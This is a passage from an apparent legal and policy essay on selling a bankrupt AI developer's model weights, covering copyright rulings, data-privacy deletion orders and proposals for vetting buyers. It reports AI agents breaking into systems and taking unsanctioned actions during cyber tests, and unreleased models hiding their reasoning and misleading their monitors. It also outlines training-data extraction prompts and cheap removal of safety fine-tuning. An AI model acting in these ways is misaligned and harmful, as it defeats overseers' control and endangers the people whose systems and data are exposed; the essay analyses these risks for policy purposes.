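The same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion. Getty Images had argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judge called this "entirely misconceived" because the weights had never stored a copy of the photographs, in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *copyright infringement and ai insights from stability ai v getty* (2025). *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that the dispute was about importing a model into Britain and distributing it there. A British buyer of a foreign developer's weights would at least import them. Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due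 to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A buyer could therefore break the law by storing a model in Munich but not by storing the same files in London. Keeping the weights out of Germany would solve only part of the problem, because the model's answers can also infringe copyright. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

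The Munich ruling covers works a model has memorised, which may be a small part of what it trained on, but removing them is hard. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filtering the model's answers, getting licences from the rights holders, or retraining. Retraining would be particularly difficult for a buyer without the developer's engineers and data records.

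Spencer Fane advises buyers to reconstruct where the training data came from and to consider insurance. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer might also ask the seller to guarantee that the model infringes nobody's rights. But that guarantee is worth little from a company about to distribute all its money to creditors, and Character.AI's standard contract also offered its assets "as is", so a sensible bidder will lower its price to account for the risk.

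### How quickly weights lose value

Even when the rights to a model are clear, it competes with newer ones. Mozilla's report gives two estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months on its index of general ability. Mozilla's own calculation, based on the length of tasks models can complete, puts it at 4.4 months.

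The length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month gap is 0.8 of a doubling. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks roughly 74% longer than the best open one (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

Bankruptcy uses up much of that lead. Character.AI filed on October 12, 2026, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* gives December 31 as the approximate closing date, 80 days later. If a frontier developer followed the same timetable and didn't improve its model during the case, a four-month lead over open models at filing would shrink to about six weeks by the time the buyer took over. Few developers would file with a brand-new model, and one that ran short of money for training half a year before filing may have no lead left over models that anyone can download for free.

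Prices show a less dramatic change. Mozilla found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months. At a steady rate, that is nearly 9% a month, or about 21% over 80 days. Prices have not fallen steadily, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026. But a buyer that planned to sell access to a general-purpose model should expect to earn noticeably less for the same work by the time it owned the weights.

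These figures apply best to general-purpose models. A model trained on rare medical records may have no open equivalent even after four years, because nobody else has the data. Users may also prefer a particular model's style, or want to keep talking to characters they know, regardless of benchmark results. The gap also varies by type of work. In September 2026, closed models still had a clear lead in professional knowledge work and in finding details in very long documents.

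The sceptics are probably right about the general-purpose weights of a developer that has been failing for some time. Their case is weaker for a specialised model, or for a frontier developer that collapses suddenly, perhaps because a lender withdraws. A lender can protect itself by valuing the data and contracts separately and assuming that the weights will be worth much less by the time it can sell them.

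### Poor collateral can still be dangerous

Selling weights can still be dangerous, even if they are worth little commercially without the rights and people around them. Someone who wants to use a model for fraud or cyberattacks doesn't need Oakmont's consent, a clean copyright record or a way to keep competitors out. A stolen copy runs just as well as the original, even though a bank would refuse to lend against it.

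Falling prices don't reduce the danger much either. A model's price depends on how it compares with its rivals, but the harm it can do depends largely on its capabilities. If it can find flaws in hospital software in October, it can still do so in December, even if its price has halved because a better model came out. Defenders may have fixed some of the flaws by then, perhaps using the better model.

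Legal risk can even favour the less careful buyer. Suppose a model would earn its owner $10 million, but there is a 20% chance that a copyright holder will win $30 million. An established company should subtract an expected loss of $6 million and bid no more than $4 million. A new company whose owners stand to lose only $1 million has an expected loss of $200,000, so it could bid up to $9.8 million. Economists call such a buyer judgment-proof because it is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, so liability does little to deter it. Lawsuits over the model's safety may deter it just as little.

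The four-month gap is a good argument for selling an ordinary chatbot without much fuss. If an equally capable open model will soon be available to everyone, a careless buyer gains only a few months' advantage, and blocking the sale achieves little. The argument is weaker for a model with a rare and dangerous skill, because the four-month figure is an average over general abilities, and a particular skill may take much longer to appear in an open model. The figure also excludes stronger models that a developer never released, which could be among the files in a sale.

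## The view that models built on unlawfully gathered data should not be sold

State attorneys general and privacy advocates tend to consider first the people whose data went into a model. Suppose a developer collects children's messages without the parental consent the law requires and trains a chatbot on them. If the developer goes bankrupt and a court sells the chatbot, creditors share money that the unlawful collection helped to earn, and the buyer gets a product it could not lawfully have made that way.

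Deleting the messages before the sale wouldn't be enough, because a developer that only had to delete data could train on whatever it liked and keep the improved model after getting caught. The model should be deleted too, or at least kept off the market until someone has established what went into it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues for such a pause in the Character.AI case. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of user data in that case.

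American law already restricts some products because of how they were made. Federal labour law bans the shipment of "hot goods", which are goods made by workers whose employer broke the wage rules. In *Citicorp Industrial Credit v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court applied the ban to a lender that had taken over a failing manufacturer's inventory, although the lender had not underpaid anyone. The lender could ship the goods once it paid the missing wages. No federal statute places a similar ban on AI models built on unlawfully gathered data, so advocates of one have to rely on a bankruptcy provision about customer records, on regulators' orders and, in Europe, on data protection law.

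### From Toysmart to Section 363(b)(1)

Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised customers that it would never share their information with third parties. When it failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued, then proposed a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer in a related market that would keep the promise. Many states thought this was too weak. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

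Congress added protection for customer records to section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code in 2005, and Baker Donelson describes it as a codification of the FTC's position on Toysmart. It works in four steps:

1. The judge looks at the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy. The restriction applies only if that policy prohibits the transfer of personally identifiable information to outsiders. The attorneys general say Character.AI made a promise of this kind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.
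2. If the sale is consistent with the policy, perhaps because the policy has an exception for a sale of the whole business, this part of the Code doesn't stand in the way.
3. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, the US trustee appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court. The ombudsman can cover what customers stand to lose or gain in privacy, the costs to them, and less harmful alternatives.
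4. After a hearing, the judge may approve the sale. The judge must consider its facts, circumstances and conditions, and must find that nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

The last step favours the seller, because the judge only has to find that no one has proved a violation. If no one objects, there may be no such proof. When the genetic-testing company Invitae sold its data in a 2024 bankruptcy, no party raised a privacy objection or asked for an ombudsman.

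The Code's definition of personally identifiable information also limits the protection. The definition covers names, home and email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and payment card numbers that people gave the company to get a product for personal use, plus other information that would identify them if linked to those details. Chat histories tied to an account plausibly qualify. A file of weights fits the definition poorly, even if the model can sometimes output a person's phone number. An ombudsman could raise the problem, but section 363(b)(1) probably doesn't separately require a judge to protect people from the sale of a model.

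### What the 23andMe court decided

The US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri discusses these rules most fully in *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* (2025). The genetic-testing company 23andMe had about 13 million customers when its sale came before the court. Hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million customers in 2023, and legal claims over the breach were perhaps the largest strain on the company's finances.

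23andMe offered to hire its own "data representative", but federal and state officials wanted an independent ombudsman. The company agreed to one in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025). The ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, filed a report of more than 200 pages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). He could not say with certainty whether the sale complied with the company's privacy policies, or rule out that it would break state genetic-privacy laws. His main recommendation was that 23andMe get each customer's express consent before transferring their data.

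Seven bidders took part in the auction of 23andMe, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, then offered $305 million, and Regeneron declined to beat it in a final round.

TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy and to always let customers delete their data or withdraw from research. It also accepted limits on future mergers and asset sales, and promised not to share personal information with insurers. Customers would get two years of identity-theft monitoring, and TTAM planned to set up an independent privacy board within 90 days of closing. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the sale, but only California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed it when Judge Brian Walsh approved it in June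 2025.

23andMe had argued that state privacy laws didn't apply because its policy allowed the sale. Walsh disagreed. He pointed out that nobody thinks a bankruptcy trustee may ignore general laws on the transfer of firearms, controlled substances or hot goods, and he saw no sign that Congress wanted personal data to be treated differently. By the same logic, a bankrupt developer would probably have to obey a state law banning the transfer of models trained on unlawfully gathered data. Walsh's decision doesn't bind judges in Delaware, but he relied partly on a 1997 Third Circuit ruling that does.

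Other parts of the decision help sellers. Walsh counted only the formal privacy policy in force on the filing date, and ignored earlier versions and assurances elsewhere on the website. Jones describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Under Walsh's approach, that assurance would not count as company policy, though it might support a separate claim for deception. A company could also loosen its policy just before filing. Walsh thought this would do limited damage because other laws would still apply and a judge could appoint an ombudsman anyway.

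The structure of the deal was just as important. The five states' laws generally require a customer's separate consent before a testing company transfers genetic data to another person or a third party. 23andMe therefore planned to move its data into a new subsidiary and sell that subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that a transfer within the corporate family to keep the same business going needed no new consent, and that the laws didn't restrict who could own the subsidiary. A developer might use the same structure to get around a law that restricted transfers of weights but not changes in who owns the company holding them.

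Walsh also declined to make customers' consent a condition of the sale, because they would deal with the same business and employees under the same policy. A consent requirement might also have led TTAM to withdraw. 23andMe could then have given TTAM ownership through a reorganisation plan, which needed no consent, but this would have cost the estate perhaps $20 million, and customers would have lost TTAM's extra privacy promises. Walsh rejected a proposed duty to use data only in customers' best interests because he could not create a system to enforce it.

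Walsh later refused to halt the sale during appeals, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*. The case shows that a buyer may accept restrictions on resale and use. But TTAM also offered the most money, so Walsh did not have to choose between privacy and price.

### Orders to delete the model itself

The FTC has gone further than section 363(b)(1) by ordering companies to delete models as well as data. Mintz (2024) traces these model deletion orders to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. The FTC's 2019 order in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* required the firm to destroy the data and any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from it. The order also covered the firm's successors and barred the firm from selling the information.

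The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had switched on face recognition by default for most users and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement, which the FTC (2021) finalized in May, required Everalbum to delete those people's photos and videos. The company also had 90 days to destroy the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' images.

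The 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required it to destroy personal information collected through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, without proper parental notice and consent, unless it had since obtained that consent, the FTC explained. The company also had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms built even partly with that information, and had to confirm this in a sworn statement, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). But there may have been no such model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not accused Kurbo of training an algorithm on the data.

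The FTC has since used the remedy more widely. It told Amazon's camera company Ring to delete algorithms derived from videos Ring had unlawfully reviewed, as CyberScoop reported. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal article whose title uses another name for the remedy, notes that regulators first applied it to models built from unlawfully collected data and later expanded its scope. In the case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for example, the FTC's main complaint was that the company's face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

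Two of the companies were in bankruptcy. Rite Aid agreed in December 2023, during its Chapter 11 case, to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. The FTC said the order would take effect once the bankruptcy court and a federal district court approved it. Bankruptcy does not generally stop a regulator from seeking such an order, because the automatic suspension of lawsuits does not apply to governments enforcing public protection laws. But Rite Aid's creditors were relying on its pharmacies for repayment, so they had little reason to fight for its face recognition software.

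Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018, the year before the FTC's order against it, and never responded to the agency's complaint. The Next Web (2019) concluded that the decision meant little by then. So neither case shows what would happen if the FTC ordered a bankruptcy estate to destroy a model that creditors were counting on.

The FTC also seems less keen on the remedy than it was. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid that month required no deletion, although OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai. Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing,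 according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary records after a breach that exposed 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

### Deletion under European law

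European regulators can also order a company to erase a model. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out when this might be justified. If a developer processed personal data unlawfully, a regulator could fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator could order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

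The remedy must be proportionate. Regulators can consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data involved, whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. A bankrupt developer could argue that it can't afford to retrain, but a regulator might just as easily treat that as a reason to choose deletion.

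The opinion also covers companies that acquire a model. If the model still contains personal data, the company should check whether the developer broke the law, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. A company that skips this check may struggle to show that its own use is lawful. If the model is anonymous, EU data protection law doesn't apply to its operation, and the developer's breach should not affect the company's use.

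A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training set, or of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. The EDPB notes that the answer may differ between a model that only employees can use and one that is open to the public. A sale could therefore weaken a developer's claim of anonymity, because it gives the buyer access to the weights.

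### What a model keeps of its training data

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Each time it gets a prediction wrong, the training software slightly adjusts its weights. After billions of these adjustments, the weights mostly capture general patterns, such as how a worried teenager tends to write. They can also hold enough detail to reproduce particular passages, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data. One user's messages are not stored in a separate part of the model, so nobody can simply delete them.

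Deleting the chat files doesn't change the model's weights, so with the same input and settings, the model will give the same answer as before. Deletion does benefit users by preventing anyone from reading the files or training on them again, but it provides no evidence about what the model retains.

Researchers have shown that some models retain many passages from their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, picked out 1,800 passages generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 that they suspected it had memorized. They confirmed that 604 came from its training data, including some with people's names and contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of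 it copied from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200.

Those models are old, and developers have since added defences. But some defences, such as filters on a model's answers, are separate from the weights, so a buyer who has the weights can run the model without those defences. Extraction tests are also better at proving that data is present than that it is absent, because even if a million prompts recover nothing, a different prompt might still work.

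Another kind of test checks for signs that a model was trained on a passage, such as unusual confidence in predicting it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests can't settle a dispute on their own. To know how often a test gives false alarms, a researcher would need a nearly identical model trained without the passage, and there usually isn't one.

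Developers can try to remove data from a model by "unlearning", which means training it further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it may only hide the material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run.

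The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the disputed data. Going back to a snapshot saved before the data entered training costs less. If a developer trained a base model on licensed text and added users' chats only during fine-tuning, the estate could still sell the base model. If the chats went into the base model, every version built on it is affected too.

### What deletion would cost

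Deleting a model can hurt the people that deletion is meant to protect. 23andMe's main creditors were current and former customers affected by the data breach, and apart from some insurance, the sale was their only obvious source of compensation.

Suppose a bankrupt chatbot developer owes $60 million to unsecured creditors, including $24 million to users whose data it misused. The business would sell for $30 million with its models and $6 million without them. Leaving aside lenders and legal costs, a sale with the models pays creditors 50 cents on the dollar, so the users get $12 million. If a regulator orders the models deleted, creditors get 10 cents on the dollar and the users get $2.4 million.

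Retraining might be a reasonable compromise. If a buyer would pay $26 million for the business with a clean model, and retraining cost $4 million, the users would receive $8.8 million. But a bankrupt company may not have $4 million, or the engineers to do the work. It may be more realistic to accept a lower bid and require the buyer to retrain the model before using it.

Advocates can reply that compensation reaches only the users who file claims. Many others, including children who don't know that a developer trained on their messages, would gain nothing from a higher price. Deletion also has a deterrent effect, mainly on lenders. If they knew they could lose a model, they would ask where its data came from before lending, much as they check land for contamination.

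The harder objection is that it is difficult to prove which data shaped which model. Orders that cover any model built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data could require a company to destroy a model worth $30 million over a few hundred messages among billions of documents. If the attorneys general must prove which messages shaped which model, they will often fail, because the evidence is in the developer's files and its engineers may have left. A developer that must instead prove its models used no unlawful data could have to destroy a lawful model because it kept poor records.

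Tracing may sometimes be possible, though. According to the states' filings that Jones describes, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. When such records exist, it seems reasonable to make the seller produce them before the auction. A court could then exclude only the affected versions, and bidders would know what they were buying.

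Even a strict rule of this kind would do little about careless buyers, because it depends on how a developer got its data, not on what the model can do. It could stop a careful company from buying a fairly harmless chatbot trained on children's messages, but could still allow a model that can break into hospital networks to be sold to the highest bidder if it was trained entirely on licensed text and code.

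## The view that capable weights need a vetted owner

People who worry most about misuse care more about what a model can do than about where its data came from. They think nobody should be able to buy the weights of a very capable model until someone has checked that the buyer can keep them secure and will use them responsibly. American law already has a similar rule for nuclear reactors. A reactor's licence can't pass to a new owner without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which considers whether the buyer has the skills and money to run the plant safely.

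### The steps of the argument

The argument for vetting buyers has four steps:

1. Some models could help people cause great harm.
2. Whoever holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can reliably take the weights back once a new owner has copied them.
4. A failing developer has little reason to turn away a careless buyer. It is too poor to pay for harm that happens later, and the people running the sale answer to creditors.

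The evidence of dangerous abilities is strongest for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke into internal systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. These models went further than their testers wanted, and someone who deliberately aimed such a model at a bank could presumably do at least as much damage.

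The evidence is thinner for biology. Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus, but their success doesn't show that a novice with the same model could do it, because they are trained scientists.

A buyer could easily remove a model's safeguards. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, reported that making a version of Meta's Llama 2 that no longer refused dangerous requests cost about $200, while training the original cost millions. The third step follows from how easy it is to copy a file, and the pressure from creditors comes from bankruptcy law.

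The argument also depends on a careless buyer outbidding the careful ones. No developer of a frontier model has yet gone through a bankruptcy auction, so this assumption is based on reasoning about incentives.

### Models the public has never used

The most worrying files in a sale might be ones that few outsiders know about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

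OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it may slow down or hold models back.

Developers can also use these models daily. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

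A sale of all a developer's models could include models like these, which may never have completed the developer's usual safety training and testing. They also start out much more capable than anything on the market, so open-weight models would take longer to catch up.

### How an honest buyer could still be careless

Suppose a company that makes hospital billing software buys a frontier model's weights to automate its work. It means no harm, but it stores the weights like any other files, and its security team has never had to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

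The bankruptcy may have weakened protection before the buyer takes over. When security engineers leave, they take with them the knowledge of which accounts can access the weights. A developer that serves its model over the internet can look for customers who are planning attacks and block them, but this monitoring may stop because it costs money and brings in no revenue. A buyer that acquires only the weights won't get the monitoring software or the records of past abuse.

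The developer's safety promises also don't transfer with the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers commit to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves, and to adding safeguards before they deploy such models. But these are largely rules that a company sets for itself. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, for example, describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps it separate from the framework the company uses to comply with California's AI safety law. Someone who buys the weights can write a different policy or have none.

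*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. A buyer of a failed developer's weights could therefore publish them and sincerely believe it was following normal practice.

### Whether a disaster could bankrupt a developer

Developers that fail slowly usually have outdated models by the time they file for bankruptcy, but a disaster could cause one to fail while its models were still among the best.

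In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive paying $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, but the company did not fund the research.

| Developer | Finances in mid-2025 | Would $20 billion in damages bankrupt it? |
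|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly not |
| xAI | Annualised revenue of about $100 million, but Elon Musk's backing and a very large computing cluster | Less likely than for other start-ups |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024; a $300 billion valuation | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Annualised revenue of about $2 billion; a valuation of about $60 billion | Plausibly, unless investors put in more money |
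| Cohere, Mistral | Annualised revenue of about $100 million and $30 million | Very plausibly |

Trout thought the outcome for OpenAI depended on its investors, who might put in more money or might rush to sell and push the company into bankruptcy. These figures are well over a year old, and Mills notes that Anthropic has since gone public, which gives it another way to raise money.

A disaster could also cost far more than $20 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that, by one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He doubts that any AI developer could pay for harm on that scale, so even the largest developers may be judgment-proof in the worst disasters.

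After such a disaster, the victims would probably be the developer's largest creditors, so they would gain most if the model that had hurt them were sold to the highest bidder.

Trout himself doubts that being judgment-proof is the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because competition for market share and founders' optimism matter more. That seems right for a developer still in business, but one that is selling its assets is no longer competing for market share. It can't pay for future harm, and it has a duty to get a good price.

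### Reasons to doubt that vetting would help

Sceptics reply that a large developer would never reach an auction, because a government would rescue it or a rich company would absorb it. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, finds a bailout unlikely, arguing that governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, and a crash would cast doubt on its strategic importance. AI companies are also unpopular with voters. After OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" in 2025, the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout.

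Absorption by another company is more plausible. Leicht thinks other companies could easily take over a failed developer's staff and computing power, and the same is presumably true of its weights. A buyer like Alphabet or Microsoft would have a large security team and enough money to cover the damage from a serious accident. But Leicht also finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without dragging down much of the industry. In a general crash, the largest companies could probably still afford to buy the weights, but smaller, careful developers might be struggling themselves.

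Another reply is that running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, which limits how much a careless or malicious owner can do. But a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it fits on two ordinary eight-chip AI servers, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Running thousands of copies at once would take thousands of servers, and a cloud provider might notice. The need for hardware is therefore a fairly serious obstacle for a small gang planning attacks on a huge scale, but a minor one for a government or anyone who needs the model for only a few days.

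The objection I would expect to trouble even supporters of vetting is about power.

If the rules required a buyer to be able to pay $20 billion in damages, only four technology giants, and perhaps xAI, would clearly have qualified in 2025, judging by Trout's figures. With fewer bidders, the weights would also sell for less, leaving less money for creditors.

Looser rules would leave more to officials' judgment. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives want clear rules for access to frontier models because they distrust case-by-case government decisions. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that developers might game any benchmarks such rules relied on.

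*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more predictable process, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. It would then agree requirements with the regulator and, before release, run experiments to show that the model met them. A regulator could extend this to changes of ownership by publishing requirements for a buyer's security, staff and resale plans. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might still use an uncertified model internally without telling anyone.

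### Why bankruptcy cancels some safety promises

A developer might try to avoid the need for vetting by signing a contract that sends its weights to a safe custodian if it goes bankrupt. US law makes this difficult. Such a term is an ipso facto clause, meaning one that takes effect because of a company's bankruptcy or insolvency.

Section 365(e)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, reproduced in National Law Review's *Bankruptcy 101*, generally makes such clauses unenforceable in executory contracts once a company has filed, if they depend on the company's financial condition, the filing itself, or the appointment of a trustee or custodian. Cooley's *Are “Termination On Bankruptcy” Contract Clauses Enforceable?* (2007) and BCLP's *Enforceability of Termination on Bankruptcy* explain that the Code treats property similarly. A trustee could therefore still sell the weights.

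Without the rule against ipso facto clauses, every well-advised creditor would demand one, leaving little for anyone else. National Law Review explains that Congress's rule stops creditors from contracting around bankruptcy or getting ahead of others. The rule makes no exception for good motives, so a clause that transfers the weights to a safety institute is as vulnerable as one that transfers them to a favoured bank.

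The rule against ipso facto clauses doesn't always apply. The law firm Holland & Knight (2006) points out that some clauses that look like ipso facto clauses are enforceable, and that some insolvent companies never file for bankruptcy. Section 365(e)(2) also makes an exception for certain contracts where the other party could refuse to perform for anyone who takes the bankrupt company's place. The owner of a base model may therefore be able to cancel a licence when the licensee goes bankrupt.

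A clause also has a better chance if its trigger is unrelated to the developer's finances. For example, a developer could agree to hand over its weights if it failed a security inspection. The handover would still need to happen before the bankruptcy filing, and preferably before the developer became insolvent, or a trustee could try to undo it.

### Six ways to protect the weights

The main proposals differ in who would hold the weights and in how well they would work once a developer had filed for bankruptcy.

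| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What triggers it | Does it survive a filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight escrow | The developer and an outside agent | An event named in the contract | Partly; a bankruptcy trigger may fail |
| Wind-down plan | The developer, then an approved buyer or custodian | Warning signs chosen in advance | The preparations do, but the judge need not follow the plan |
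| Mandatory insurance | The developer or its buyer | A law covering anyone with a capable model | Yes, while someone pays the premiums |
| Shared liability | The developer or its buyer | Damages that one company can't pay | Yes, because other companies owe the money |
| Government custody | A public agency | A purchase, or a law allowing the agency to take the weights | Yes, with payment or a suitable law |
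| Deletion | Nobody, if no copy survives | A decision by the board, a judge or a regulator | Deletion beforehand is final; afterwards it needs official approval |

**Weight escrow** already exists as a commercial service. According to *What is AI escrow*, by the escrow company Codekeeper, an agent stores the material, and a customer can ask for it if the developer becomes insolvent, closes or seriously breaches the contract. The agent tells the developer, allows time for a dispute, and then delivers the files. Contreras (2022), in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, treats escrow as a way to avoid some of the problems that bankruptcy causes for licences. The law firm Finnegan advises customers to get a licence to the escrowed material at the start, with its use conditional on a later event, because section 365(n) preserves only rights that a customer already has when the developer files for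 bankruptcy.

This protects customers, but it creates another copy and may deliver it to someone nobody has vetted. A version designed for safety would release the weights only to an approved owner. It would also have to stop the developer from selling its own copies, perhaps by giving the agent part of the key that unlocks them. That could work for retired models in storage, but a developer needs usable copies of any model it runs every day.

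**Wind-down plans** come from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to file plans, often called living wills, for how they could fail in an orderly way. Under the Act, these plans don't bind a bankruptcy court. An AI developer's plan would still be useful, because much of it would not need a judge's cooperation. The developer could list every copy of its weights, pay for secure storage in advance and promise bonuses to security staff who stayed. It could also identify suitable buyers early, which would help if a sale had to close within three months.

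**Mandatory insurance** would pay victims and could also produce a vetting system. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. He proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, through a specialised insurer that the major developers would ideally own together. He would not let a developer set up its own private insurer. If the requirement applied to anyone who held a capable model, a bidder would need cover before it could take the weights, and an insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to inspect the bidder's security.

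Insurance is a limited safeguard. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win business or settled for superficial checks. Cover of $20 billion would also pay for only 16% of a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. But insurance should continue during a bankruptcy, since a judge can end a Chapter 11 case or convert it to a liquidation if the company lacks appropriate insurance and this puts the public at risk.

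**Shared liability** would make other developers pay what the responsible one couldn't. Friedman would divide the bill by each company's risk, using measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage and the responsible developer could pay only $12 billion, the others would owe the remaining $38 billion. One that accounted for 30% of their combined risk would pay $11.4 billion. Rivals would then have a strong reason to watch each other and, if one failed, to keep its models away from a careless buyer.

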